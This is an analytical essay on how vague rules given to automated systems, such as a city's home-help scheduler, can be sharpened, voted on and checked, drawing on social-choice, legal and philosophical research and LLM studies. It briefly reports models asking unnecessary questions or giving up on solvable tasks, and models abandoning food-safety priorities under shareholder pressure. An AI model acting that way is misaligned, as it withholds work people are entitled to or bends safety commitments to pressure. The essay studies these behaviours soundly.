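| Respect freedom of thought, religion and so on | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
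| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

Disagreement over the rule about threats to humanity was at first about equivalent to one of the 12 readings differing from the rest in every conversation. After the rewriting, it was equivalent to one reading differing in 8% of conversations.

This is a large improvement in agreement, but some of it probably comes from asking for less. Three of the five rules changed from requiring something to banning its opposite. A strict reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule about torture because it does nothing to oppose torture, but nobody could say that the recipe condones it. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues use the torture rule as an example of how meaning can shift, and they admit that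 their method does not guarantee that a new rule matches its author's intent. The city could get the same kind of agreement by replacing "respect families' wishes about timing" with "do not schedule a visit at a time the family has refused". Supervisors would rarely disagree about that rule, but it could allow a visit at three o'clock to a family that asked for nine.

The other remedy leaves the rule unchanged and tells the interpreter how to read it. Some judges keep closely to the text of a law (textualism), while others ask what the law is for (purposivism). On a narrow reading, the council's words about timing might cover only the time a visit starts. A broad reading would consider their purpose, which is to let families plan their day, so failing to warn a family about a delay would also be a breach.

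He and colleagues tested these two methods and ten more specific ones on five models, using the five rules the models had disagreed about most. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no instructions on how to read the rule. But not every method helped with every rule, and only a few helped with the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit. Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly, though this also varied by rule.

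Allowing fewer methods of interpretation can increase disagreement even when everyone follows them correctly, although the researchers argue that it can only reduce it. If ten of 12 readings give a yes and two give a no, disagreement is 0.65. It rises to 1 if the city then permits only the two that give a no and two of the others. Choosing a method is also a substantive decision, because the narrow and the broad reading sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same case. The council would be deciding part of what "respect" means, even if it thought it was only settling procedure.

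Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim of both remedies. While He and colleagues treat disagreement as a fault to remove, interpreters who disagree about what benefits humanity may each have a reasonable view. Making every model give the same answer would hide the disagreement, which might be worse than leaving it visible. This objection seems right for "fair" and less so for "around nine". A family that wants to know when to expect the helper gains a lot from a consistent reading, and loses little if the city draws the line at 9:20 rather than 9:30.

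The same measure could also find cases for the council to decide. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule, and asks why a legal system should wait for a suitable case when it already knows that a question is open. The city could apply a dozen readings of the council's sentence to last year's schedules, which would cost very little, and pick out the cases where they conflict. Councillors could then decide those cases and publish the decisions with their reasons, as legislatures leave a record of their debates for later interpreters. The bedridden man's daughter would again have something definite to quote, and an elected official to blame for it, though neither she nor her father would have had a say in the decision.

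## How can the wishes of those affected bind a system?

The city could give the bedridden man and his daughter a say in four ways. It could ask for their advice and then decide for itself. It could collect rankings from everyone concerned and combine them with a voting rule. It could have engineers build several programs and let the people affected choose one. Or it could give those people a veto, so that the program runs only if they agree.

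If the daughter has only given advice, officials who disagree with her get their way. If she has a vote, her wish counts in every decision, but others can outvote her, much as a program can trade a soft constraint against other aims. If she chooses between programs, her choice binds the city, but she can choose only from those its engineers have already built. A veto works like a hard constraint, and she can use it without defining "fair", but it only stops the program and leaves open what the city should do instead.

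### Models that vote

Combining rankings belongs to social choice theory, which *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) lists separately from civic participation. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied it to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each making over 100 choices on a busy day, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted a program to help, but someone had to decide how much extra driving a needier recipient was worth.

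The researchers studied this with 23 participants: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Fifteen completed every session. Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two invented organisations, which differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. Software then worked out how much weight the person gave to each factor. Later, participants wrote scoring rules by hand, compared the two models, and chose the one they thought represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five the handwritten one.

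The two methods could bring out different priorities in the same person. One employee stressed travel time when she compared organisations, because the pairs reminded her of daily work, but stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules. She kept the learned model because she thought it was closer to practice. A man from a recipient organisation kept his handwritten rules, although they matched 76% of his answers to new questions, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

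For each donation, every person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A recipient gets one point from each model for every recipient ranked below it, so with three recipients the points are 2, 1 and 0. All but one of the participants wanted votes to depend on people's roles. On average they gave the staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three employees therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each donor had fewer than two.

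Suppose the program has to choose between a pantry near the donor, one far away and one halfway:

| Votes | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | Near | Halfway | Far |
| Recipients and volunteers, 43 | Far | Halfway | Near |
| Donors, 11 | Halfway | Near | Far |

The halfway pantry wins with 111 points, against 103 for the near one and 86 for the far one, although it is the first choice of only 11 votes. This voting rule suits a community that wants compromises, but it tempts people to exaggerate. If one employee falsely puts the halfway pantry last, it drops to 96 points and the near one wins. If all three employees do so, the far pantry wins with 132, the result they like least. Changing the voting rule will not remove this temptation. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with three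 or more possible winners, every rule except a dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

Lee and colleagues then reran 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index was 68 under the dispatchers and 42 under the program. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations under the dispatchers and about 20% under the program. The program also shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5 and sent more food to poorer areas.

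It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the voting. The researchers compared the program only with the dispatchers and with random choice. The dispatchers' uneven pattern was unintended, and arose partly because they tended to remember organisations they had used recently. A program that ranked every organisation by one engineer's weights might have done just as well. Participation did change people's attitudes. Participants said that involving several groups made the program seem fairer, though one volunteer trusted the non-profit less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. The staff learned that they had overestimated how much some volunteers cared about short drives.

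The people who eat the food had no vote, because the non-profit had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the food arrived. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The city would do something similar if it asked the helpers about visits but not the bedridden man. A dispatcher also makes the final decision about each donation, after the program shows the 12 highest-scoring organisations and how each group ranked them. Most participants approved of this, since a dispatcher may know things the program doesn't, but it makes their combined vote only advisory.

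### An adjudicator outside the language model

People can also choose between whole programs if someone supplies the candidates, which a language model can do easily. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Decision-Language Model, the system for phoning women in India, in which a language model both writes the candidate reward functions and picks one. Verma and colleagues found that this system did badly on requests naming two groups, such as "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". Sometimes it picked a candidate that helped one group and harmed the other, even when another candidate was at least as good for both.

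Their Social Choice Language Model separates the two jobs. The language model writes 20 candidates. A separate program, the adjudicator, scores each candidate on each part of the request, either by simulating the calls or by asking a language model for a rating. It then combines each candidate's scores into one using a welfare function chosen by the user, which can favour the highest sum, minimum or product.

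Suppose the council wants to give priority to people who live alone and people who cannot get out of bed. The table shows, with invented figures, how many per cent better each group would fare than under the present schedule:

| Proposal | Living alone | Bedridden | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | **45** | 5 | 200 |
| B | 18 | 16 | 34 | **16** | 288 |
| C | 30 | 12 | 42 | 12 | **360** |
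| D | 15 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 150 |

The adjudicator picks A if the council cares about the total, B if it cares most about the group that gains least, and C if it uses the product. It never picks D, because B is better for both groups. The adjudicator prevents plain mistakes, but the council still decides between A, B and C when it chooses the welfare function. Using the minimum can also mislead, because these scores measure improvement over the present. If the present schedule neglects bedridden people, B may leave them far worse served than everyone else.

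The researchers tested 12 two-part requests in simulations with 2,100 women, of whom health workers could phone 210 at a time. With simulated scores, the adjudicator produced a higher total gain and a higher minimum gain than the Decision-Language Model, whichever welfare function it used. The researchers then added requests to leave the distribution of benefits among other groups unchanged. When these were included in the Decision-Language Model's prompt, the gains for the groups it was supposed to favour fell from 6.8% to slightly below zero, and the side effects hardly shrank. When the adjudicator scored the same requests separately, the gains were 15.4% and the side effects fell by about two thirds. Scoring each wish separately was thus much more effective than adding it to the prompt, at least in simulations where the researchers had to invent the effects of a phone call.

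Errors in the scores can reduce welfare only by a limited amount. Suppose every score is between α and 1/α times its true value. At worst, the winner is overrated by a factor of 1/α and the best candidate is underrated by a factor of α, so the winner achieves at least α² of the best possible welfare, or 81% if α is 0.9. This guarantee assumes that the true scores measure what the user meant.

The "voters" in this system are the parts of one user's request, not the people affected by the calls. Verma and colleagues say that it could easily handle requests from several people. The city could then enter each family's wish separately. Vineis and colleagues go further by giving each stakeholder a function that scores possible outcomes and using software to compare decision strategies by those scores. But they assume that someone has already obtained reasonably accurate functions, which is the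 hard part when the wish is imprecise.

### Priorities the model already has

Telling a language model what every group wants and asking it to weigh the wishes would be simpler, but the model may already favour some groups. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B eight business decisions, each with requests from shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and advocates of sustainability. When a firm had to reduce costs, for example, shareholders asked for aggressive cuts and employees asked it to avoid layoffs. The model ranked the five groups 50 times for each decision, 400 rankings in all. Park repeated this with a version that had been through alignment training, in which developers adjust a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm.

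Shareholders came first in 69% of the rankings before the training and 28% after it, while customers went from 8% to 42%. But the training hardly made the model more even-handed. Park converted the ranks to points and added up how far each group's average share of the points was from an equal fifth. The total fell from 0.316 to 0.300, on a scale where the same ranking every time would give 0.4. A city that used either version would be applying priorities that nobody in the city had chosen.

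These are the model's priorities when nobody tells it which group matters most. In another experiment, Park tested how four models respond to pressure, using 20 choices between two options. In one, contamination at a food factory is legal but rising, and the factory can either halt production or carry on and monitor it. To apply pressure, Park added a short text about shareholders' interests, a financial crisis or competition. When a model had favoured the option in line with its developer's values, the pressure reversed its majority answer in 67% of cases for Llama before alignment training, 8.8% for Llama after it, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

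Park's explanation is that training allows a model to move only a limited distance from its usual behaviour. If it normally chooses an option with probability p, where p is more than one half, a reversal requires a distance of at least

½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

This is 0.51 for an option it chooses 90% of the time and 1.61 for one it chooses 99% of the time. Before alignment training, Llama chose the favoured option only 58% of the time on average in the cases counted, so a small push was enough.

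Park concludes that better prompts cannot solve this problem, but the experiments do not establish this. The added texts described a company's situation without giving an explicit order of priority, and a city may be glad if a model refuses to relax food safety for the sake of shareholders. Park's formula for the ranking task also gives a minimum distance of only about 0.045 between the trained model's priorities and equal ones. Equal priorities could still be hard to reach, since this is a lower limit, but nobody tried to reach them. The city can test its own model by running last year's cases twice, once with an instruction to put families first and once with an instruction to put helpers first, and checking whether the schedules change.

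### A wish to have no program

Amsterdam consulted the people whom its welfare program, Smart Check, would affect. In autumn 2021 officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, its members thought that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the intrusion into applicants' privacy was disproportionate. They also worried about using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. The Pulitzer Center reports that they wrote in their letter that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

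The city removed age and some other characteristics, took more care with personal data, and went on to the 2023 pilot. This dealt with objections to particular settings, but the members' main wish was that the program should not exist. Changing the weights or the threshold still leaves a program that scores applicants. Even if the threshold were so high that the program flagged nobody, the city would still process everyone's data. A vote on the settings would not have helped unless "no program" had been one of the options. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can even hold back social justice. It calls for forms of participation in which people can express more.

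Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was too much emotion about the benefits system and too much fear of another scandal. The fear was reasonable, since the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud in an earlier scandal involving an algorithm.

This kind of distrust also exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. They chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human official's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than non-recipients did. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would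 trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right to appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

The survey choices were hypothetical, and recipients' distrust of AI does not prove that human officials treat them better. But the surveys are a good reason to ask recipients directly rather than rely on what well-meaning outsiders think they want. They are also a reason not to rely on the average response, because recipients made up only about 20% of the American sample and everyone else's opinions would dominate it.

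### Who has the last word

Vineis and colleagues mention the charge of "participation washing", meaning consultation that gives people no real power. Amsterdam could face this charge because the city used the advice that improved its program but did not follow the advice to drop it. When the alderman stopped the project 20 months later, the stated reason was the risk of discrimination, not the recipients' objection.

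In January 2024 Amsterdam's elected city council abolished the Participation Council. The city government said an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) sets the rules for a successor, whose members the city's executive appoints. Members may advise on their own initiative, and the executive must expressly consider advice that arrives in time but need not follow it.

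The consultation did change which characteristics the program used, and Openresearch.amsterdam notes that the elected councillors later had similar concerns. There are also serious arguments for leaving the decision to the councillors. Residents can vote them out, but not a panel of advisers. Councillors answer to taxpayers and to people whom the program might have helped, and the city had projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. Finally, a veto protects whatever is already in place, which here meant caseworkers with biases of their own.

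The weakness of this argument is that elections protect a small group poorly, especially if, as the Max Planck surveys suggest, other people misjudge what its members would accept. A veto therefore seems easier to justify when a program burdens one group almost exclusively, as Smart Check did. A veto makes less sense when allocating the popular morning visits, since any household could block a schedule that favoured another, and the visits might never take place.

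A city that will not give a group a veto could at least require its elected officials to answer the group's objections publicly before anyone builds the program. Amsterdam first consulted the Participation Council after two years of work, when stopping would have meant abandoning that work.

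## What should a system do when it is unsettled whether an option breaks the constraint?

Whoever makes the final decision about a constraint, the program will keep meeting cases that nobody has decided. Suppose a family has asked for a visit "around nine", and the program has to decide today whether a helper may come at 9:40. The city already has all the evidence there is about whether 9:40 is acceptable, so estimating a probability does not suit this doubt the way it suits a weather forecast, which more evidence can improve.

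The philosopher Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, makes the same distinction using a promise made at a party. A recording would help to show whether you promised if you have forgotten what you said, but not if you remember every word and the words were ambiguous.

Philosophers called epistemicists think borderline cases are a form of ordinary uncertainty. In their view, "around nine" ends at an exact minute, which depends on how the whole community uses the phrase. Nobody can know which minute it is, because slightly different habits of speech would have moved it. If they are right, a program may handle borderline cases with probabilities. But it would have no source for those probabilities, because nobody has ever learned the exact minute from a past case.

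### Three start times and five cut-offs

The city doesn't need probabilities if it lists the precise meanings it would accept for "around nine". Suppose officials accept five possible cut-off times, and a helper could come at 9:05, 9:40 or noon.

| Start | Cut-off 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:30 | 9:45 | 9:55 | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 of 5 |
| 9:40 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | 2 of 5 |
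| Noon | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 5 |

The strictest rule allows only options that satisfy every sharpening of the constraint, so here it allows only 9:05. This suits a hard constraint, such as the ban on leaving frail people without help for dangerously long, because a breach is far worse than a detour. But if the helper is free only at 9:40 or noon, the rule forbids both times and doesn't rank 9:40 above noon.

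The most lenient rule allows any option that satisfies at least one precise version of the constraint, so both 9:05 and 9:40 are acceptable. Because the program is also designed to reduce travel, it will use the extra leeway whenever that helps, and in practice the city will have adopted the 9:55 cut-off for everyone.

A program can also weigh each option by the share of sharpenings it passes, which gives 9:40 a score of 0.4. This looks like a fuzzy degree, but shares obey the laws of probability. No sharpening counts 9:40 as both around nine and not around nine, so that combination scores 0, whereas the fuzzy minimum would give it 0.4. The weakness is that the score depends on the list. If the officials had listed only the quarter-hours 9:15, 9:30 and 9:45, then 9:40 would have scored one third. (A similar test, with sets of weights in place of cut-offs, can show whether a judge's verdict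 really follows from the stated criteria.)

### Picking a sharpening and sticking to it

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, rejects this sort of averaging. His main example is a machine that changes people so radically that it is indeterminate whether they survive. Alpha is about to go in, and someone called Omega will come out. Alpha cares only about himself. For $100 now, which he could otherwise spend on a farewell party, a broker will pay Omega thousands. Williams puts these values on the outcomes for Alpha:

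| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine killed half its users, Alpha could average the outcomes, getting 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, and he should invest. But Alpha knows everything that will happen to his body and mind, so there is no chance event to average over. Williams concludes that Alpha may do either, since each choice is best on one sharpening, but wants him to choose at random, with chances that match the share of sharpenings favouring each option.

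Choosing an option at random is different from deciding to follow a coin flip. If Alpha is Omega, following the coin gives him 55 on average, while investing would give him 100. If he is not, following the coin gives him −95 on average, while refusing would give him −90. Following the coin is therefore not the best choice on either sharpening, so Williams's theory forbids it, along with most other compromises.

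Random choice would suit a city badly, because two families with the same request could get different treatment for no reason. The theory is more useful on the choices that follow. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Accepting is best if Omega is someone else, so it is permissible on its own. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he loses $50 for nothing, whoever Omega is. A city makes the same mistake if it orders a taxi to get a helper to a family by 9:20 because 9:40 would be too late, then pays to cancel it because 9:40 is near enough.

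To prevent this, Williams has each action rule out the sharpenings on which it was wrong, so that later choices use only those that remain. Once the city has ordered the taxi because 9:40 was too late, it may no longer count 9:40 as around nine. A court that follows its own precedents does much the same, and Williams thinks the theory suits unsettled questions of law.

Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to binding people to their earlier choices in this way. She argues that no norm of rationality is essentially about how a person's attitudes or actions at different times fit together. On that view, Alpha's having invested yesterday cannot by itself make it irrational for him to cancel today. Moss compares him to someone torn between values that have no common measure, and we don't usually call such a person irrational for changing their mind.

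The objection has some force for Alpha, who answers only to himself, but it matters less for a city. Families have planned their mornings around the last ruling, and other families can fairly ask for the same treatment. Both facts give the council reasons at the time of the new decision, so it could agree with Moss about rationality and still keep to its cut-off.

Waiting causes a different problem, which Williams credits to the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a few dollars, worth one point, to decide in five minutes instead of now. Alpha knows that he will then choose at random, so waiting is worth less than investing now on one sharpening (56 against 100) and less than refusing now on the other (−94 against −90). Under the theory, he should turn down the money, although he could take it and still do in five minutes whatever he would have done now. One of Williams's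 replies is that Alpha can decide now what he will do after the wait. Williams doubts that people can make such plans for every contingency, but a scheduling program can at least store its cut-off for "around nine" before the first case comes up.

### Dominated options and compromises

Freedom to pick any sharpening also lets in some bad choices. In a narrow sense, respecting families' wishes about timing means starting visits on time. In a broader sense, a late visit is also acceptable if the city warned the family. Suppose the program has drafted three schedules of 100 visits:

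| Schedule | On time | On time, or late with a warning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| C | 70 | 95 | 165 |

Williams's rule allows schedule A, because no schedule has more visits on time. But B has just as many and also warns ten families, so there is no reason to choose A. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, uses a case with this structure as a counterexample. He calls an option like A "indeterminacy-dominated", meaning that some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

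Bales offers two replacements and does not choose between them. The first, Modest, allows an option if it is best on at least one sharpening and no other option dominates it, which leaves B and C. The second, Cardinal Hedging, adds up each option's values across the sharpenings, giving some sharpenings more weight if they deserve it, and allows only the option with the highest total, which is B.

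He also considers allowing every option that is not dominated, but finds this too permissive. Bertha, who faces the same machine as Alpha, can have $100 now, $1,000 for the person who comes out, or $50.01 for each. No option dominates the split, but compared with taking $100 now, it gains her two cents if she survives and costs her $49.99 if she doesn't. Adding each option's value to her if she survives to its value if she doesn't gives $1,000 for the later payment, $200 for the earlier one and $150.03 for the split, so Cardinal Hedging rejects the split.

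Modest and Cardinal Hedging differ over compromises that are not best on any sharpening, or precise reading, of the constraint. Suppose councillors are divided between equal shares (two visits per household) and priority for need (six visits for each bedridden household and one for each of the others). A schedule that gives each bedridden household four visits and the others one or two each is neither best nor worst on either reading. Modest forbids this schedule because it is wrong on both readings, but Cardinal Hedging may allow it.

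For a word like "fair", the compromise seems better. Councillors who mean different things by the word may all prefer it to losing outright, and being slightly wrong on both readings is often less bad than being badly wrong on one. But someone has to decide how much priority for need a gain in equality is worth, and the council never specified that exchange rate. For "around nine" there is less to compromise over, and the city can pick a cut-off and publish it. Whatever rule the city uses, it should discard dominated options first, because that requires no exchange rate.

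### Small steps

All these rules judge one choice or a few, but a program makes thousands. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,000 settings above zero, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking, but at the top setting he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

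Quinn thought the man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), hold that there need not be any particular step he ought to have refused. Besides wanting money, he has a vague aim, such as a life without serious pain. No single turn of the dial defeats that aim, so he may take any one of them, but he must stop before he has taken so many that he loses it.

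A visit can also end up breaking the constraint through a series of small changes that each look acceptable alone. Suppose the latest allowed start could be any minute from 9:10 to 9:59, which gives 50 sharpenings of the constraint, and the program starts the visit one minute later each week to save a little travel. Moving the visit from 9:24 to 9:25 crosses the cut-off on only one sharpening. If a checker looks only at each week's change, "this doesn't break the constraint" is right on 49 of the 50 sharpenings every time. But after 50 weeks the visit has moved from 9:10 to 10:00, which breaks the constraint on all of them.

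Comparing each start time with the family's request, instead of with last week's visit, would show that 10:00 is too late. It would not show where to stop before then, and sticking to past choices can make that harder to decide. Williams works through the arithmetic for a row of colour patches running from red to orange, and the same reasoning applies to the visit. Of the 50 possible cut-offs, only five allow a start at 9:55. But once the program has accepted every minute up to 9:54, only six cut-offs remain, and five of them allow 9:55. A time that would look late on its own now looks like the natural next step. This is a good reason for the city to fix its cut-off before the start times begin to drift.

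Some breaches don't show up in any single decision, even if the checker compares it with the original wording. Suppose two households want the only nine o'clock visit on Mondays. One of them has to get it, so a supervisor could not object to either choice in a given week. If the same household gets it 20 weeks running, the arrangement is plainly unfair, even though no single decision was. Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer suggests that the program should keep count and make sure the other household gets enough Mondays, without fixing which ones.

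### Acting, asking and relaxing

Often the program can act without settling what the words mean. If the request is for "around nine" and a helper is free at 9:05, the program doesn't need to decide whether 9:40 would also count. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a procedure on this idea. The program finds the acceptable options under each admissible set of preferences or aims. If some option is acceptable under all of them, it acts. If each set has acceptable options but no option is acceptable under all of them, it asks the question that would decide the matter. If no option satisfies the hard constraints, no answer about preferences can help, so it proposes the smallest permitted change to a constraint.

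One study tested four models on 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment for a group and sharing out objects. The tasks came in pairs with the same kind of gap or conflict, but the model had to ask or relax a constraint in one task and could go ahead in the other. Exact software worked out the right response, so the study used no LLM judge. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should have gone ahead, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. A home-help program that made the same kind of error would phone families to ask about a 9:40 visit when 9:05 was free.

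Better instructions removed many of these errors. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues specified what an answer must contain and asked for evidence, such as an acceptable action under each possible set of preferences. Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 97.6%, and Claude's from 85.7% to 94.2%. The city could likewise have its program write down what each sharpening allows before deciding whether to ask, but the city would have to list the sharpenings itself. In the tests, the possibilities were few and exact, and a preference task left only two possible rankings.

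Two months earlier, *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) had found models making the opposite mistake. The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model from OpenAI on questions about people's rankings, including some questions that the rankings did not settle. For example, if a family prefers Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday, we can't tell whether it would rather have visits on Monday and Thursday or on Tuesday and Wednesday.

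With lists of 50 items, the models were right 85% to 100% of the time when the ranking settled which bundle the person preferred. When it did not, they said so in at most 20% of their answers. In at least 80%, they picked the bundle with the single best item, even when that meant preferring one item to 20 others. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Counting an answer as correct if it named its assumption raised the scores by at most 17 percentage points. When the models wrote code to answer such questions, they were always wrong because they had built the assumption into the program.

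The two studies used different models and tasks, but the answers they allowed probably explain part of the difference in results. Li and colleagues told the models that they could ask, whereas Hosseini and colleagues at first gave no hint that a question might have no answer. Adding that option later helped on some tasks and caused new errors on others. When the models were told they could return nothing if no solution existed, they detected more of the impossible problems but also gave up on more of the solvable ones. On another question that the rankings left open, GPT-5.2 chose an "uncertain" option 63% of the time and Gemini never did. A city that adds an "unclear" button therefore needs to test it on clear cases as well as borderline ones.

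### How often people decline

People decline to choose fairly often when they can. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people 15 imaginary cases in which two patients needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. Participants could ask for a coin flip instead of picking a patient, and did so in about 30% of their answers. Another 60 people had to pick a patient.

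When people had to choose between the patients, the more popular one got 83% of the vote. When they could ask for a coin flip instead, splitting the coin-flip votes equally gives that patient 77%. The two figures should match if those who wanted a coin flip saw no difference between the patients, so at least some people who lean one way still prefer not to decide. McElfresh and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that each patient is better in some respect or that neither option is good enough. If a supervisor declines to say whether a 9:40 visit broke the constraint, the program shouldn't record half a breach.

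In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put similar cases to models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, and even Claude, which did so most often, chose it much less than people did. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference overall. Even without a coin option, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' choices.

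The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models learned to ask for a coin flip, but over 60% of their requests came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip. A model can thus learn roughly how often people want a coin flip without learning in which cases they want one. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason not to judge a program by how many cases it refers to a supervisor.

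It is also debatable whether a model should decline to choose because people do. Some people decline because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome, which is no reason for a program to decline. Dickerson and colleagues worry more that a confident answer hides disagreement among reasonable people. That concern applies to the home-help program, but the program could address it by making a choice and marking the case as a close call, so that the helper still sets out.

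Handing a case to someone else also has consequences. While a supervisor considers whether a gap between visits is dangerously long, the gap gets longer, so for that constraint the program should send a helper before asking the supervisor.

Asking about "around nine" is easier, and each answer can save later questions. If the family says 9:40 is fine, the program can drop every cut-off before 9:40 and need not ask about 9:35 next week. With 50 possible cut-offs, six well-chosen questions would find the exact minute, because each can halve the list. Few families would put up with six questions, and the schedule usually won't depend on the exact minute. "Fair" is harder, because the bedridden man's daughter and her neighbour may give opposite answers, and neither has the authority to decide for the other. A question about what the city owes each of them has to go to the council.

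## How can one tell whether a single decision met the constraint?

Suppose the helper's visit began at 9:40, and a supervisor has to record whether that respected the family's request for "around nine". If the city had adopted a cut-off, a clerk could decide by checking the time. Without one, the supervisor has to use her judgement, and the natural way to check it is to ask somebody equally qualified.

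### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, show how badly this can go even among people with long training. Four language models wrote 360 answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the severity of any harm it might do. They used written descriptions of the scores, and had first spent 90 minutes practising on other examples and discussing their differences.

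The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on the eight factors, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. The measure can understate how well raters agree, because it also falls when the answers are similar in quality. A score was typically about half a point from that answer's average. The psychiatrists differed more over answers about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts than over answers about ADHD, but only by about 0.14 of a point.

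They agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveys the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, whom the paper calls C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

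The agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was −0.20. It can fall below zero because two scores drawn at random from all the scores may both be 2s given by C, while two scores for the same answer always come from different people.

Carelessness does not produce 332 identical scores, and the psychiatrists explained the scores in interviews afterwards. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both readings of "boundaries" are reasonable, and each psychiatrist seems to have applied one consistently. This is strong evidence that their disagreement was one of principle.

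Jafari and colleagues think the same is true of the other factors. They describe A as putting safety first, B as caring most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and C as attending to cultural context. The evidence for this is thinner, because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. People can also usually give a coherent account of their choices afterwards. The harm scores are hard to interpret too, because the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. If the first description is right, C was the strictest rater on boundaries and the most lenient on harm, which does not fit a single demanding philosophy well.

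The usual remedy is to have the raters talk until they agree. The researchers doubt that this would work here, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care, and because long discussion may produce conformity rather than insight. Averaging is no better, since a 4 and a 2 make a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view of the answer. But a clinic can set a usable standard without finding out who is right. It can require every answer to include a statement that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check. Psychiatrist A may still think this is a bad requirement, just as a family that believes in equal shares may reject the council's meaning of "fair", but the two psychiatrists would no longer record different facts about the same answer.

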